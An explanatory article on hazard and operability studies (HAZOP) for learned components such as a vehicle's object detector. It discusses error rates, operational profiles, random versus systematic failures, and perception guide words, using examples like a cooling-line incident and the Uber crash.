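# Statistical error rates and discrete deviations in the hazard analysis of learned components

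## What a HAZOP worksheet records and what an error rate measures

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers reviews a design part by part, looking for deviations, which are ways a part could depart from its design intent. The British company Imperial Chemical Industries laid the basis of the method in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, and other chemical firms adopted it after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintains the standard for the method, IEC 61882. The current edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers software as well as chemical plants. The team records its findings on a worksheet, where each row describes one deviation.

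Safety engineers now use the same method on learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. One example is the object detector in a vehicle that brakes by itself. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) analyses a vehicle that must brake for a stationary car. The detector must find the car in the camera images in time for the vehicle to brake.

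Suppose a HAZOP row for this detector records the deviation "stopped car not detected", and in testing the detector misses the car in 5% of the frames (single camera images) that contain one. Neither the row nor the miss rate can be derived from the other. The row has no place for the 5%, and the 5% does not determine whether the vehicle will hit anything. In a test of 100 approaches with 20 frames each, a 5% miss rate means 100 missed frames out of 2,000. If the detector misses one frame in every approach, the vehicle probably brakes in time on all of them, but if it misses all 20 frames in five approaches, the vehicle hits five cars.

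### How a study proceeds

The team first divides the system into parts small enough that it can state what each one is for. In a chemical plant, such a part, called a node, is typically a pipe or a vessel. For each node, the team writes down the design intent and chooses the parameters that express it, such as flow, temperature or pressure. It then combines each parameter with guide words, which suggest kinds of departure from the intent. IEC lists seven basic guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Four more (early, late, before, after) deal with time and order. "No" and "flow" together give the deviation "no flow". The team skips pairs that make no sense. Lihou points out in *Hazard & Operability Studies* that "no temperature", for example, would mean absolute zero.

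For each deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow from it, and what the design already has to prevent it or limit its harm. If these safeguards look too weak, the team recommends an action.

Beginners tend to confuse deviations with their causes and consequences. Lihou gives the example of a cooling-water circuit, where the deviation is that the water stops circulating and the failure of the pump is a cause. In a maintenance example from Primatech's *Understanding HAZOP Deviations*, the step is "replace the gasket", the deviation is a gasket of the wrong specification, and the leak that a novice might write down is a consequence. The distinction matters for learned components because a deviation describes a departure from intent without specifying what failed. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, contrasts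 this with failure mode analysis, which starts from the ways a component can fail. A HAZOP team can therefore write "stopped car not detected" without knowing how the detector works, but the next column is harder to fill in.

### A complete row for a cooling line

A real incident provides most of a row in a HAZOP worksheet. *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a batch reactor that needed chilled water to hold its temperature once the reaction had started. To regulate the water, the designers had chosen a control valve that opens when it loses air pressure or power, so that a utility failure could not cut off the cooling. The valve stayed closed anyway because the mechanical linkage between its actuator and its positioner had broken, even though the signal on the control screen was "fully open".

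| Worksheet entry | Cooling line |
|---|---|
| Node | Chilled-water line to the reactor's heat exchanger |
| Design intent | Carry enough chilled water to hold the batch at reaction temperature |
| Parameter and guide word | Flow, no |
| Deviation | No flow |
| Cause | Broken linkage leaves the control valve closed |
| Consequence | Reactor overheats; possible runaway reaction, overpressure and chemical release |
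| Safeguards | High-temperature alarm; low-flow alarm; manual emergency bypass; emergency shutdown that dumps the batch into a containment pit |
| Action | Inspect the linkage on a schedule; measure the position of the valve stem directly; open the bypass automatically on low flow |

The actions are illustrative. The chain from overheating to release comes from Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), who describe it in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* as the typical result of losing cooling water. The remaining entries follow the incident.

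Each entry gives an engineer something to do. The cause is a part that a technician can inspect and replace. According to the US Department of Energy's handbook on process hazards analysis, DOE (2004), teams in most studies identify causes down to the single component, such as one numbered control valve that fails open. If nobody can think of a cause for a deviation, it drops out of the analysis, however bad its consequences would be. In the handbook's worked example, a cooling-water chlorination system, the team considered low flow in the chlorination loop, wrote "None identified" under causes and left the rest of the row empty. Lihou recommends a stock phrase for such cases. A team that trusted the "fail-open" label on the reactor's valve could have found no cause and dropped the deviation in the same way.

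The consequence column records how bad the outcome is and how quickly it arrives. DOE and Lihou both say the team must describe what happens if the protective systems do not work. Lihou imagines a team that finds an alarm on a valve, writes "minimal consequences" and moves on. Had the team looked further, it would have found that the closed valve leads to a loss of containment and a risk of fire within three minutes, too fast for an operator to respond to an alarm. Alarms were also not enough in the reactor incident. Both sounded, but over seven minutes the operator could not find the problem and did not open the bypass. The emergency shutdown then dumped the batch into the pit, and chemicals escaped into the environment, though nobody was hurt.

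Once the team knows the consequence, it can judge the safeguards. Haugen and Rausand sort safeguards by whether they detect a deviation, compensate for it, prevent it, stop it from escalating or relieve the process of it. On the cooling line, the alarms detect the deviation, the bypass compensates for it and the shutdown stops it from escalating. Only the shutdown worked without a person, which is a good reason to automate the bypass. According to Lihou, actions either remove the cause or reduce the consequences, and the team should try to remove the cause first. Scheduled inspection of the linkage addresses the cause, while an automatic bypass reduces the consequences.

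The team did not need a probability to fill in this row. Haugen and Rausand call HAZOP a qualitative technique, and Bagajewicz, in *HAZOP Studies*, teaches students that it does not address risk, since the probability of a deviation "can be high or very low". Teams still sometimes judge likelihood informally. In another DOE example, a ruptured line could release hydrogen fluoride and kill people, but the action column reads "No Action: Unlikely event". The team had judged the rupture improbable because the piping was protected against impact, and had put no figure on it. Some companies assess frequency explicitly. Mocellin and colleagues include the frequency of each deviation among the things to identify, and describe a risk matrix that ranks scenarios by frequency and severity. These are additions to the classical worksheet, which needs only a credible cause and a consequence worth avoiding.

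### What the detector's test report measures

A learned detector takes a frame and outputs a list of objects. Each entry has a position (usually a box drawn on the image), a label such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 that is supposed to express how likely the entry is to be right. The software discards entries whose score falls below a chosen threshold. To test the detector, engineers run it on frames in which people have already marked the real objects, and compare its list with those marks.

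The two possible errors are false negatives, where the detector does not report an object that is present, and false positives, where it reports an object that is not there. The counts below are invented, and for simplicity no frame contains more than one stopped car.

| | Detector reports a stopped car | Detector reports none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stopped car present | 1,900 | 100 (false negatives) | 2,000 |
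| No stopped car present | 80 (false positives) | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,980 | 8,020 | 10,000 |

An error rate is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the component is wrong. This table gives three error rates, depending on which frames are counted. The detector is wrong on 100 of the 2,000 frames that contain a stopped car (5%, the figure in the test report), on 80 of the 8,000 frames without one (1%), and on 180 of all 10,000 frames (1.8%). All three rates are correct, but leaving out the 5% figure would make the detector look better.

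If an object is rare, a detector can have a low overall error rate and still miss it every time. Suppose that only one frame in 1,000 on the road contains a stopped car. A detector that never reports anything would have an error rate of 0.1%, far lower than the one in the table, but it would miss every car. For the braking example, the miss rate therefore has to be calculated using only the frames that contain a stopped car.

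Even the 5% belongs to a particular set of frames. Say that 1,500 of the 2,000 frames with a stopped car come from clear days and 500 from rain at dusk, and that the detector misses 15 of the former (1%) and 85 of the latter (17%). The reported rate is an average, weighted by how often each condition occurs in the test set:

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 17% = 5%

If the same detector is used in a fleet that meets half of its stopped cars in rain at dusk, its miss rate becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 17% = 9%. In a dry region, where only one stopped car in a hundred appears in such conditions, the miss rate is about 1.2%. The model and its threshold are the same in both cases, and only the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use, differs. An error rate for the detector is therefore incomplete without an operational profile, much as a car's braking distance is incomplete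 without a speed and a road surface. The calculation also assumes that the rates of 1% and 17% stay the same wherever the detector is used, but the rate for rain at dusk may be different in another country, with other cars and other street lighting.

The confidence score comes with each output, so it does not average over thousands of frames as an error rate does. It can be read as a probability only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match the observed share of correct outputs. Suppose that 400 of the 1,980 reported cars have a score close to 0.9. If the detector is well calibrated, about 360 of them are real. If only 340 are real, the observed share is 85%, and the detector is overconfident in that range.

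Calibration has two limits that matter for braking. Engineers measure it on a set of labelled inputs, so it can shift with the operational profile, as the error rate does. It also covers only what the detector reports. A car that the detector missed has no score, so the calibration figures for the 1,980 reports leave out the 100 false negatives in the table, which are the errors that could lead to a crash.

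### What the row takes for granted

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that HAZOP assumes a problem can arise only when a system deviates from its intended design. The cooling-line row depends on four narrower assumptions, each of which is doubtful for the detector.

One is that somebody or something can detect the deviation when it occurs. On the cooling line, the low-flow alarm did this despite the misleading control screen. On the road, nobody has marked the real objects in advance, and a missed car produces the same output as an empty lane. A single miss may not even be a deviation. IEC defines design intent as the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour". If the designers want every stopped car reported, each miss departs from the intent. But if they specified a miss rate of at most 5%, one missed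 frame can fall within the intent, and the guide word "no" does not apply to it.

The row also requires an identifiable cause. Investigators found a broken linkage after the reactor incident, but after a missed car they may find nothing broken, only circumstances that make misses more common, such as the bad weather and unusual-looking object that Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention. It is a separate question whether such a miss is a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same circumstances do, or a matter of chance.

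The team must also be able to trace the consequence from the deviation. Without cooling water, a reactor of this kind heats up, and an engineer can estimate how fast. A missed frame has no fixed consequence. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that a single false negative may do no harm, because the vehicle can brake harder a moment later, but repeated misses during the same approach may end in a collision.

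Finally, the row relies on safeguards separate from the part that failed, so the bypass and the emergency shutdown could work even though the valve was broken. A confidence score, by contrast, comes from the same model as the error it should warn of, and a second detector that uses the same camera in the same rain may miss the same car.

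## Whether a model's error is a fault or a chance event

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with electrical and electronic systems whose failure could hurt someone. Its general standard, IEC 61508, divides their failures into random hardware failures, for which engineers estimate a rate, and systematic failures, which they try to remove by changing the design. When a learned detector misses a stopped car, the error has features of both.

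### Failures with a rate and failures with a cause

Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes both definitions from the standard, which describes a random hardware failure as one that happens at a random time because the hardware has degraded. Nobody can say when one relay will fail, but equipment with many parts fails at a predictable rate. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, counts such failures per billion hours of operation, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. If a part fails ten times per billion hours, a fleet of a million cars, each with one such part and driven 300 hours a year, would see about three failures a year.

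A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Ordinary repairs usually leave the cause in place, and an engineer can deliberately cause the failure by simulating the cause. A note to the definitions adds that nobody can accurately quantify the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the consultancy exida, the standards committee left systematic failures out of the failure-rate calculation because it thought a change could permanently fix them.

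The broken linkage on the cooling line could be a random or a systematic failure. If it wore out after years of service, the failure was random, and a new linkage of the same type solves the problem. If the designers chose a linkage too weak for the valve, the failure was systematic, and the replacement will break too.

| | Random hardware failure | Systematic failure | Missed car |
|---|---|---|---|
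| Origin | Hardware degrades | Mistake in specification, design, manufacture or operation | Weights that came out of training |
| Same circumstances again | May work or fail | Fails again | Fails again on the identical frame |
| Identical replacement part | Helps | Does not help | Does not help |
| Rate | Predictable | Not accurately predictable, under IEC 61508 | Measurable for a stated operational profile |

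Given the same frame, a trained detector with fixed weights performs the same calculations and returns the same list of objects, although tiny rounding differences between processors could change the result in a borderline case. Its misses therefore look systematic in every row of the table except the last. The standard also classes them as systematic by default, since that group includes any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure. The 5% miss rate is the main thing the engineers know about the detector's misses, yet the standard treats systematic failures as having no usable rate.

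Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the detector in both ways. They write that faults in the detector model are systematic but that its input is stochastic, meaning that it varies by chance. Some of the variation comes from electronic noise in the camera, and some comes from the weather, the scenery and the appearance of the other car, which nobody can specify completely. They therefore model the camera and the detector together as a source of random errors and estimate the distribution of those errors by testing.

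The car industry has dealt with the awkward fit partly by writing another standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 26262 covers systematic and random failures but was not designed for the performance limits of AI components. Those limits fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. This division can leave a gap. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, switching the feature on by mistake received no safety integrity level, because the driver stays responsible for the vehicle. Their ISO 21448 analysis of the same feature found a hazard that could cause severe injuries, and they traced one possible cause to a learning problem in the perception software.

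### One set of failing images, two error rates

A completely predictable detector can have an error rate. Suppose there are only 1,000 possible images of a stopped car. The detector always finds the car in 980 of them and always misses it in the other 20, all of which show a car with its boot lid raised. Two fleets use the detector. One is made up of ordinary commuter cars, which seldom come up behind an open boot, and the other of breakdown trucks, which often do.

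| | Commuters | Breakdown trucks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images the detector misses | 20 | the same 20 |
| How often each of them comes up | 0.005% of encounters | 0.25% of encounters |
| Error rate | 20 × 0.005% = 0.1% | 20 × 0.25% = 5% |
| Expected misses in 10,000 encounters | 10 | 500 |

In general, the error rate is

Σ p(x) · e(x)

where the sum runs over all images x, p(x) is the probability that image x comes up, and e(x) is 1 if the detector misses the car and 0 if it finds it. Everything about the detector is in e, which contains only ones and zeros. Chance enters through p, the operational profile. The detector fails on 2% of the images in the catalogue, but neither fleet has an error rate of 2%. Somebody who knew the 20 images and could choose what the detector sees could produce any rate from 0 to 100%.

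The same reasoning applies to the 17% miss rate in rain at dusk from the earlier test report. The detector missed 85 of 500 frames, and it would miss the same 85 if the engineers reran the test, so its result on each frame is not random. The rate is 17% only because the description "rain at dusk" is too coarse to separate those 85 frames from the other 415.

### The precedent in ordinary software

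Software engineers had this argument long before learned detectors were common in cars. A conventional program does not wear out either, and a bug that makes it fail once will make it fail whenever the same input and internal state recur. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, nevertheless treat its failures as a random process. On their account, a program starts with a finite number of faults, which are triggered unpredictably during use. Each fault has its own rate, which depends on how often the inputs that expose it occur.

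Debugging yields less and less, on this view, because faults with high rates tend to cause failures early, and the faults that remain cause them rarely. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was about 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold between those two points, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

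Littlewood and Strigini (2000) point out in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that the word "systematic" causes confusion. It correctly describes how a fault produces a failure, but it wrongly suggests that engineers can do without probabilities. They need probabilities because they do not know which inputs will arrive or which untried inputs would fail. Both kinds of uncertainty apply to the detector. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply this approach to learned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They measure the "probability of misclassification per random input". Because the input is what is random, they include the operational profile explicitly in the assessment.

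Not all safety engineers accept the software precedent. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that most such calculations assume the same chance of success on every run. They describe a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 correct runs, so the next run is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February, so if it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run without failure for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Standards also differ. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software in one of its parts, despite the note in its definitions, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not accept failure rates for software.

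Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that both examples break the rules of the method. A Bernoulli process is a series of trials that each succeed or fail, with the same probability every time and no influence from earlier trials. The counter carries over from run to run, so the runs are not independent. The date is an input, and no leap day occurred in the test period, so the test supports no conclusion about leap days. Ladkin's own example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It has one input line and resets its memory after each shutdown command, and reactor operators have decades of experience with its operating conditions.

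Ladkin is right about the logic, but a road detector is much further from those conditions than the shutdown device. Its input is a whole street scene, so Daniels and Tudor's warning that it is very hard to identify everything in the environment on which software depends applies to it more than to most programs. Successive frames are also not independent trials. If they were, and each had a 5% chance of a miss, the probability of 20 misses in a row would be about 10⁻²⁶. Yet the 5% in the earlier example could come from five approaches in which the detector missed every frame. A complete approach to a stopped car is a better trial, provided that the software starts each approach in the same state and the approaches are not near-copies of one another.

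### Whether anyone can locate and repair the error

So far the detector resembles an ordinary program with an unknown set of bugs, but it differs more when someone tries to correct it. A programmer who learns that software crashes on 29 February can look for the lines that handle the calendar, correct them and check that other dates still work. The detector has no line of code about raised boot lids. The usual remedy is to add images of open boots to the training data and retrain, which shifts weights throughout the network and can change its output on unrelated frames.

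Suppose the retrained detector misses 80 of the 2,000 test frames instead of 100. Retraining may have removed 40 of the old misses and added 20 new ones, in frames that the previous version handled correctly. Vehicles on the road may have been relying on those correct detections. Daniels and Tudor note that a statistical reliability claim holds only for the version that engineers tested, so the engineers have to make new measurements for the retrained detector.

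Researchers have also developed ways to repair a network directly, by calculating a small change to selected weights. A simplified case shows what is difficult about this. Let the last step of the detector compute a raw score

s = w · h

where h is a list of numbers that the earlier layers have extracted from the frame, and w is a list of weights. The detector reports a car if s is at least 0.50. For a missed car with features h₀, the score is 0.40, and the engineers want to raise it by δ = 0.15. The smallest change to the weights that does this is

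Δw = δ h₀ / (h₀ · h₀)

The repair alters a single layer by the smallest possible amount, but it also changes the score of any other frame by δ × (h₀ · h) / (h₀ · h₀). If a shadow on an empty lane has features similar enough to make the fraction 0.8, its score rises by 0.12, from 0.42 to 0.54, and the vehicle now brakes for the shadow.

The engineers can add the shadow to a list of frames whose scores must not change and solve for a different Δw. This works as long as h₀ is not a weighted sum of the protected frames' features. Repair methods for real networks are more elaborate, but many also correct the outputs for chosen inputs while keeping the outputs for others unchanged. Some can guarantee the result for every input on the list. Similar calculations can change a single fact in a language model, and researchers then test whether unrelated answers have stayed the same. They need that test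 because the guarantee covers only the listed inputs, and almost none of the frames encountered on the road are on the list.

A learned error is therefore harder to remove cleanly than a bug, though bugs are also harder to remove than the definition of a systematic failure implies. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Programmers can usually read the code to work out which other inputs a change will affect, but people who train networks mostly have no such code to read.

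### Human operators

Safety analysts have long treated human operators as components that make mistakes at some rate but have no faulty part to replace. In human reliability analysis, which developed largely around nuclear power, they assign a probability of error to a task such as reading a gauge or opening a valve, and adjust it for conditions such as stress, training and the time available. For the reactor in the cooling-line incident, an analyst could estimate the probability that an operator fails to find the problem and open the bypass within seven minutes, without identifying the mental error that would cause the failure.

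The standards classify operator mistakes differently. The technical report ISO/TR 12489, which the IADC Lexicon quotes under *Random Failure*, counts errors in routine operation from inattention, stress or tiredness as random failures. IEC 61508 lists human error in the operation of hardware among the causes of systematic failures. The same slip can therefore go into either group, depending on which document the analyst follows. An analyst who treats it as random will look for its probability, while one who treats it as systematic will look for a cause such as a confusing display or a bad procedure. Both approaches are useful, and a plant may need both.

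The comparison with human error gives some support to assigning the detector an error rate, but it has limits. A detector that misses a frame will miss an identical frame again, whereas an operator may get the same situation right the second time. If 1,000 drivers approach the same stopped car, a few may be looking away, but 1,000 vehicles with the same weights and nearly the same view may all miss it. An error rate based on human practice would hide these shared failures, and two detectors with the same weights provide much less of a check on each other than two people do.

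### Whether a rate excuses leaving the errors in place

Calling errors random can be an excuse not to investigate them. A team that treats a miss as a systematic failure has to look for the cause and change the design, but a team that counts it as part of a 5% error rate may just compare the rate with a target and move on. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether, considering them infeasible to obtain and a dangerous temptation to self-delusion.

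There is evidence that people get used to unreliable software. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2000 that makers of office software carried reported bugs over into the next release, and that users often blamed themselves when a program failed. Because users accepted poor dependability, it became inevitable. This did not require a formal error rate, however, and a published rate might have made the poor dependability harder to ignore.

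Littlewood and Strigini answered in 2011 that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. The critics want better development practices, but to show that one set of practices is better than another, they would have to argue that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequency. Similarly, without a miss rate for each condition, nobody could work out how much more often the detector will miss cars when it is used in a fleet that often drives in rain at dusk.

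The objection is stronger for errors that the engineers already know about. The argument for probabilities depends on not knowing which inputs will fail, and Littlewood and Strigini say that anyone who did know could fix the fault. Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can correct them, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. A team that has only an assessment figure still needs to do debug testing. In the example, 85 of the 100 misses came from rain at dusk, so the engineers have a specific problem to investigate even if they cannot point to a faulty weight. If retraining does not solve it, they can stop the vehicle from driving itself in those conditions. That is a change to the operating procedures, one of the remedies listed in IEC 61508 for a systematic failure.

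## Writing errors, low accuracy and misplaced confidence as deviations

Researchers have tried several kinds of entry for the detector in the deviation column of a HAZOP. Some describe a single output, such as one frame in which the detector misses the car. Others describe a sequence of outputs, or the detector's performance over all the inputs it will receive. An error rate fits more naturally into an entry that covers many outputs, but such an entry makes it harder to say when the deviation occurs.

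### Guide words for a single output

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, adapt the guide words to perception systems, the sensors and software that build a vehicle's picture of the road. The software that decides when to brake has only this picture, so if the picture leaves out a stopped car, a correct decision rule can still cause a crash. They therefore look for states in which the picture differs significantly from the real scene. They specify "significantly" because every picture lags slightly behind the world and every sensor has limited resolution.

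In the 1990s, engineers simplified HAZOP for software in a method called SHARD, implicitly assuming simple data such as single numbers. Camera images contain far more, so Molloy and McDermid went back to the original eleven guide words. They added "intermittent" and dropped "before" and "after", because they care about what is in the picture, not the order in which the system found it. The right-hand column below applies their list to the braking vehicle.

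| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant object | No report of the stopped car |
| Less | Misses several objects | Reports one car in a queue of three |
| Part of | Misses an element of the scene | Reports a car but not the trailer behind it |
| As well as | Invents an object | Reports a car in an empty lane |
| More | Invents several objects | Reports a queue where there is one car |
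| Other than | Assigns the wrong class | Reports the car as a road sign |
| Reverse | Gets a sign or direction wrong | Reports the car as driving away |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safety requires | Brakes for a car that is still far off |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | Reports the car inside the braking distance |
| Intermittent | Finds an object in some images only, or changes its class | Reports the car in every second frame |

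Several of these words overlap. "No", "less" and "part of" describe false negatives, and "more" and "as well as" describe false positives. Molloy and McDermid use one photograph of partly hidden pedestrians to illustrate "no" and "part of". They concede that experience may reduce the five words to two, although "more" and "less" could still help with miscounted objects.

Whether a deviation is dangerous depends on the situation. In one of their examples, a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck. They consider this unlikely to be hazardous because the false truck disappears as the car moves on. Another Tesla identified the moon as an amber traffic light, and a car that slows down for the moon could be hit from behind. Their worksheet therefore has a column for the type of road. If a lane-keeping system detects more lane markings than there are, the vehicle may drift across lanes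 on a motorway or into oncoming traffic on an ordinary main road.

The classical worksheet works fairly well for errors of this kind. "Stopped car not detected" describes a deviation from intent that either happens in a given frame or does not, although the entry has no field for the miss rate.

Counting errors still requires someone to choose a threshold. Test software pairs each reported object with a real one, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives 2 metres as one limit in use for the distance between them. If the detector places the stopped car 1.9 metres from its true position, the report counts as correct. At 2.1 metres, the software finds no match and records one false negative and one false positive. The team would then record both "no" and "as well as" as deviations, although the position error has grown by only 20 centimetres.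 *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) deliberately sets a similar threshold, treating a measurement error as a failure once it is large enough that doing so is the cautious choice.

### Wrong classes and vague ones

"Other than" covers every wrong class, but mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may matter much less than mistaking a pedestrian for empty road. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* proposes listing these errors separately with a version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from component failures. For a classifier, Czarnecki takes the failure modes from the confusion matrix, a table that compares the true class of each object with the class the model reported.

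The method also allows vague answers. Suppose a classifier knows pedestrians, cyclists and "other", which means background. Czarnecki adds a class that covers pedestrians and cyclists together, and another that covers anything at all. With three true classes and five possible answers, the matrix has 15 cells:

- 3 cells contain correct and specific answers;
- 5 contain correct but vague answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist" for a pedestrian;
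- 7 contain wrong answers, such as "other" for a pedestrian.

Czarnecki calls the vague answers under-classifications. They let an analyst include uncertainty in a worksheet without writing down a probability. If a model gives a score of 0.55 to "pedestrian", 0.40 to "cyclist" and 0.05 to "other", the software could report the most specific class whose total score reaches 0.90, which is "pedestrian or cyclist" at 0.95. The analyst can then ask what the vehicle does with that answer, as with any other output. The scores still have to be roughly right. If the model had wrongly given 0.95 to "other", the software would have reported empty road with no sign of uncertainty.

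Czarnecki judges each cell by how the vehicle would act on the answer, counting both the added risk and the lost progress. For the braking vehicle, "some obstacle" is as good as "car" if it brakes equally hard for both. Salay and colleagues turned the same idea into a measure called incurred severity, which *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* summarises. It is a difference:

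incurred severity = S(action chosen from the reported scene) − S(action chosen from the true scene)

S is the worst harm that the action could cause. A missed car far away in another lane might score zero, because the vehicle would have driven on anyway. To calculate the measure, the analyst needs to know how the vehicle chooses its actions, so an update to the driving software can change the severity of a perception error even if the detector stays the same.

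The direction of a confusion can matter too, although an accuracy figure counts both directions equally. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses FMEA to rank misread signs, and gives the example of a 60 km/h limit read as 120. The reverse mistake would make the car drive too slowly on a fast road, which is a different hazard with different safeguards.

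FMEA also has a standard place for frequency, which the classical HAZOP worksheet lacks. Analysts score each failure mode for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection, and often multiply the three scores. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from "failure unlikely", below 0.01%, to "failures inevitable", above 5%. The braking detector's miss rate of 5% is at the edge of the top category, and its 17% miss rate in rain at dusk is well inside it. A detector that missed 60% would get the same occurrence score as one that missed 17%, because the scale was made for parts that rarely fail.

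Detectability strongly affects the product. One error in the medical example gets a severity of 8 and a detection score of 10, because users would probably not notice it. Another gets 5 and 3, because its output would look wrong. If both occurred equally often, the first would score more than five times as high (80 against 15). The medical paper questions whether multiplying such scores is meaningful. Still, the advantage of keeping the rate in its own column, rather than calling it a deviation, is that the failure mode remains a particular wrong output and the rate describes how often it happens.

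### When the error is in the sequence

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate two guide words. They count the identification of Herzberg, 1.2 seconds before the impact, as "late". They classify the preceding seconds as "intermittent" because the software kept reclassifying the object it was tracking.

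Each reclassification did more damage than a wrong label alone would have, because the software discarded the object's past positions and had to predict its motion without them. At one point it predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road. A team that looked only at single frames would have found some wrong classes but could easily have overlooked the effect of switching between them.

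Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that "intermittent" could be a special case of "no", but they list it separately so that analysts will think of it. In their worksheet for lane centring, intermittent recognition of lane markings leads to erratic driving, whereas with no markings the vehicle cannot work out its position in the lane.

The guide word comes without a number, and for a learned detector this is a problem. Take a detector that misses each frame with a probability of 5%, and suppose for the moment that the misses are independent. The probability that it misses at least one of the 20 frames in an approach is

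1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

On this reading, "intermittent" would describe about two in three approaches, and the vehicle would brake normally in most of them. A useful entry needs a limit on the misses. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to specify patterns such as a vehicle within 20 metres being missed in at least 30% of frames. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) counts a pedestrian detector as failing if its rate of correct detections is too low over any sequence of N images.

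Such a limit is stricter than the same percentage applied to a long-run average. If the requirement is 95% over every 20 frames, a detector fails when it misses more than one. A detector that averages exactly 95% would break this rule in about 26% of approaches, again assuming independent misses. To break it in only one approach in a thousand, it would need a miss rate of around 0.23% per frame. Real misses cluster, which changes these figures and makes stating the length of the run even more important.

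Defining a deviation over a run is useful because an event such as two misses in 20 frames has a beginning and an end, and somebody with a marked recording can point to it. However, it is difficult to choose the limit without looking ahead to the consequence. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) discuss the same problem for late signals in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*. They would class a delay as an intermittent failure if the system can make up for it, and as a complete loss of function if the delay is significant. They accept that engineers can make such judgements in practice but consider them problematic as a method, since an analyst then has to know the effect before naming the failure. A HAZOP team works in the other order, from deviation to consequence.

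### Low accuracy on an underwater vehicle

Qi and colleagues go further and put accuracy itself on the worksheet. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock by itself and steers into it. Cameras feed a learned object detector called YOLO, which locates the dock so that other software can plan a path. Qi and colleagues call their method HILLS, and it applies HAZOP separately at three levels:

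| Level | What the team examines | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| System | Users, hardware and the data passing between parts | No action |
| Machine-learning life cycle | Collecting and labelling data, choosing settings, deploying the model | Wrong label |
| Inside the model | Layers of the network, or blocks of layers in a large one | Imprecise extraction of features |

At the system level, the rows resemble the one for the cooling line. If the vehicle takes no action, the current pushes it off course. One cause is a camera that sends no data, and an acoustic guidance system can serve as a backup.

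The guide words change at the life-cycle level. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" to an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). All of these describe the data or the settings, not a model that works less well than expected.

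In one example, the deviation is a wrong label, the cause is a person's labelling mistake, and the result, further along the row, is "low prediction accuracy". Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because a bad model can only cause an accident through the rest of the vehicle. To mitigate it, they suggest checking the labels and keeping the classifier's accuracy or reliability for critical objects above a threshold X.

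A rate now appears in both the hazard column, as too low, and the mitigation column, as high enough. The mitigation entry is a requirement and does not explain how to meet it. On the cooling line, the equivalent would be listing "keep the flow above X" as a safeguard against low flow, when an engineer would still need a pump, a bypass or an alarm. The check on the labels is closer to an ordinary safeguard, because somebody can carry it out.

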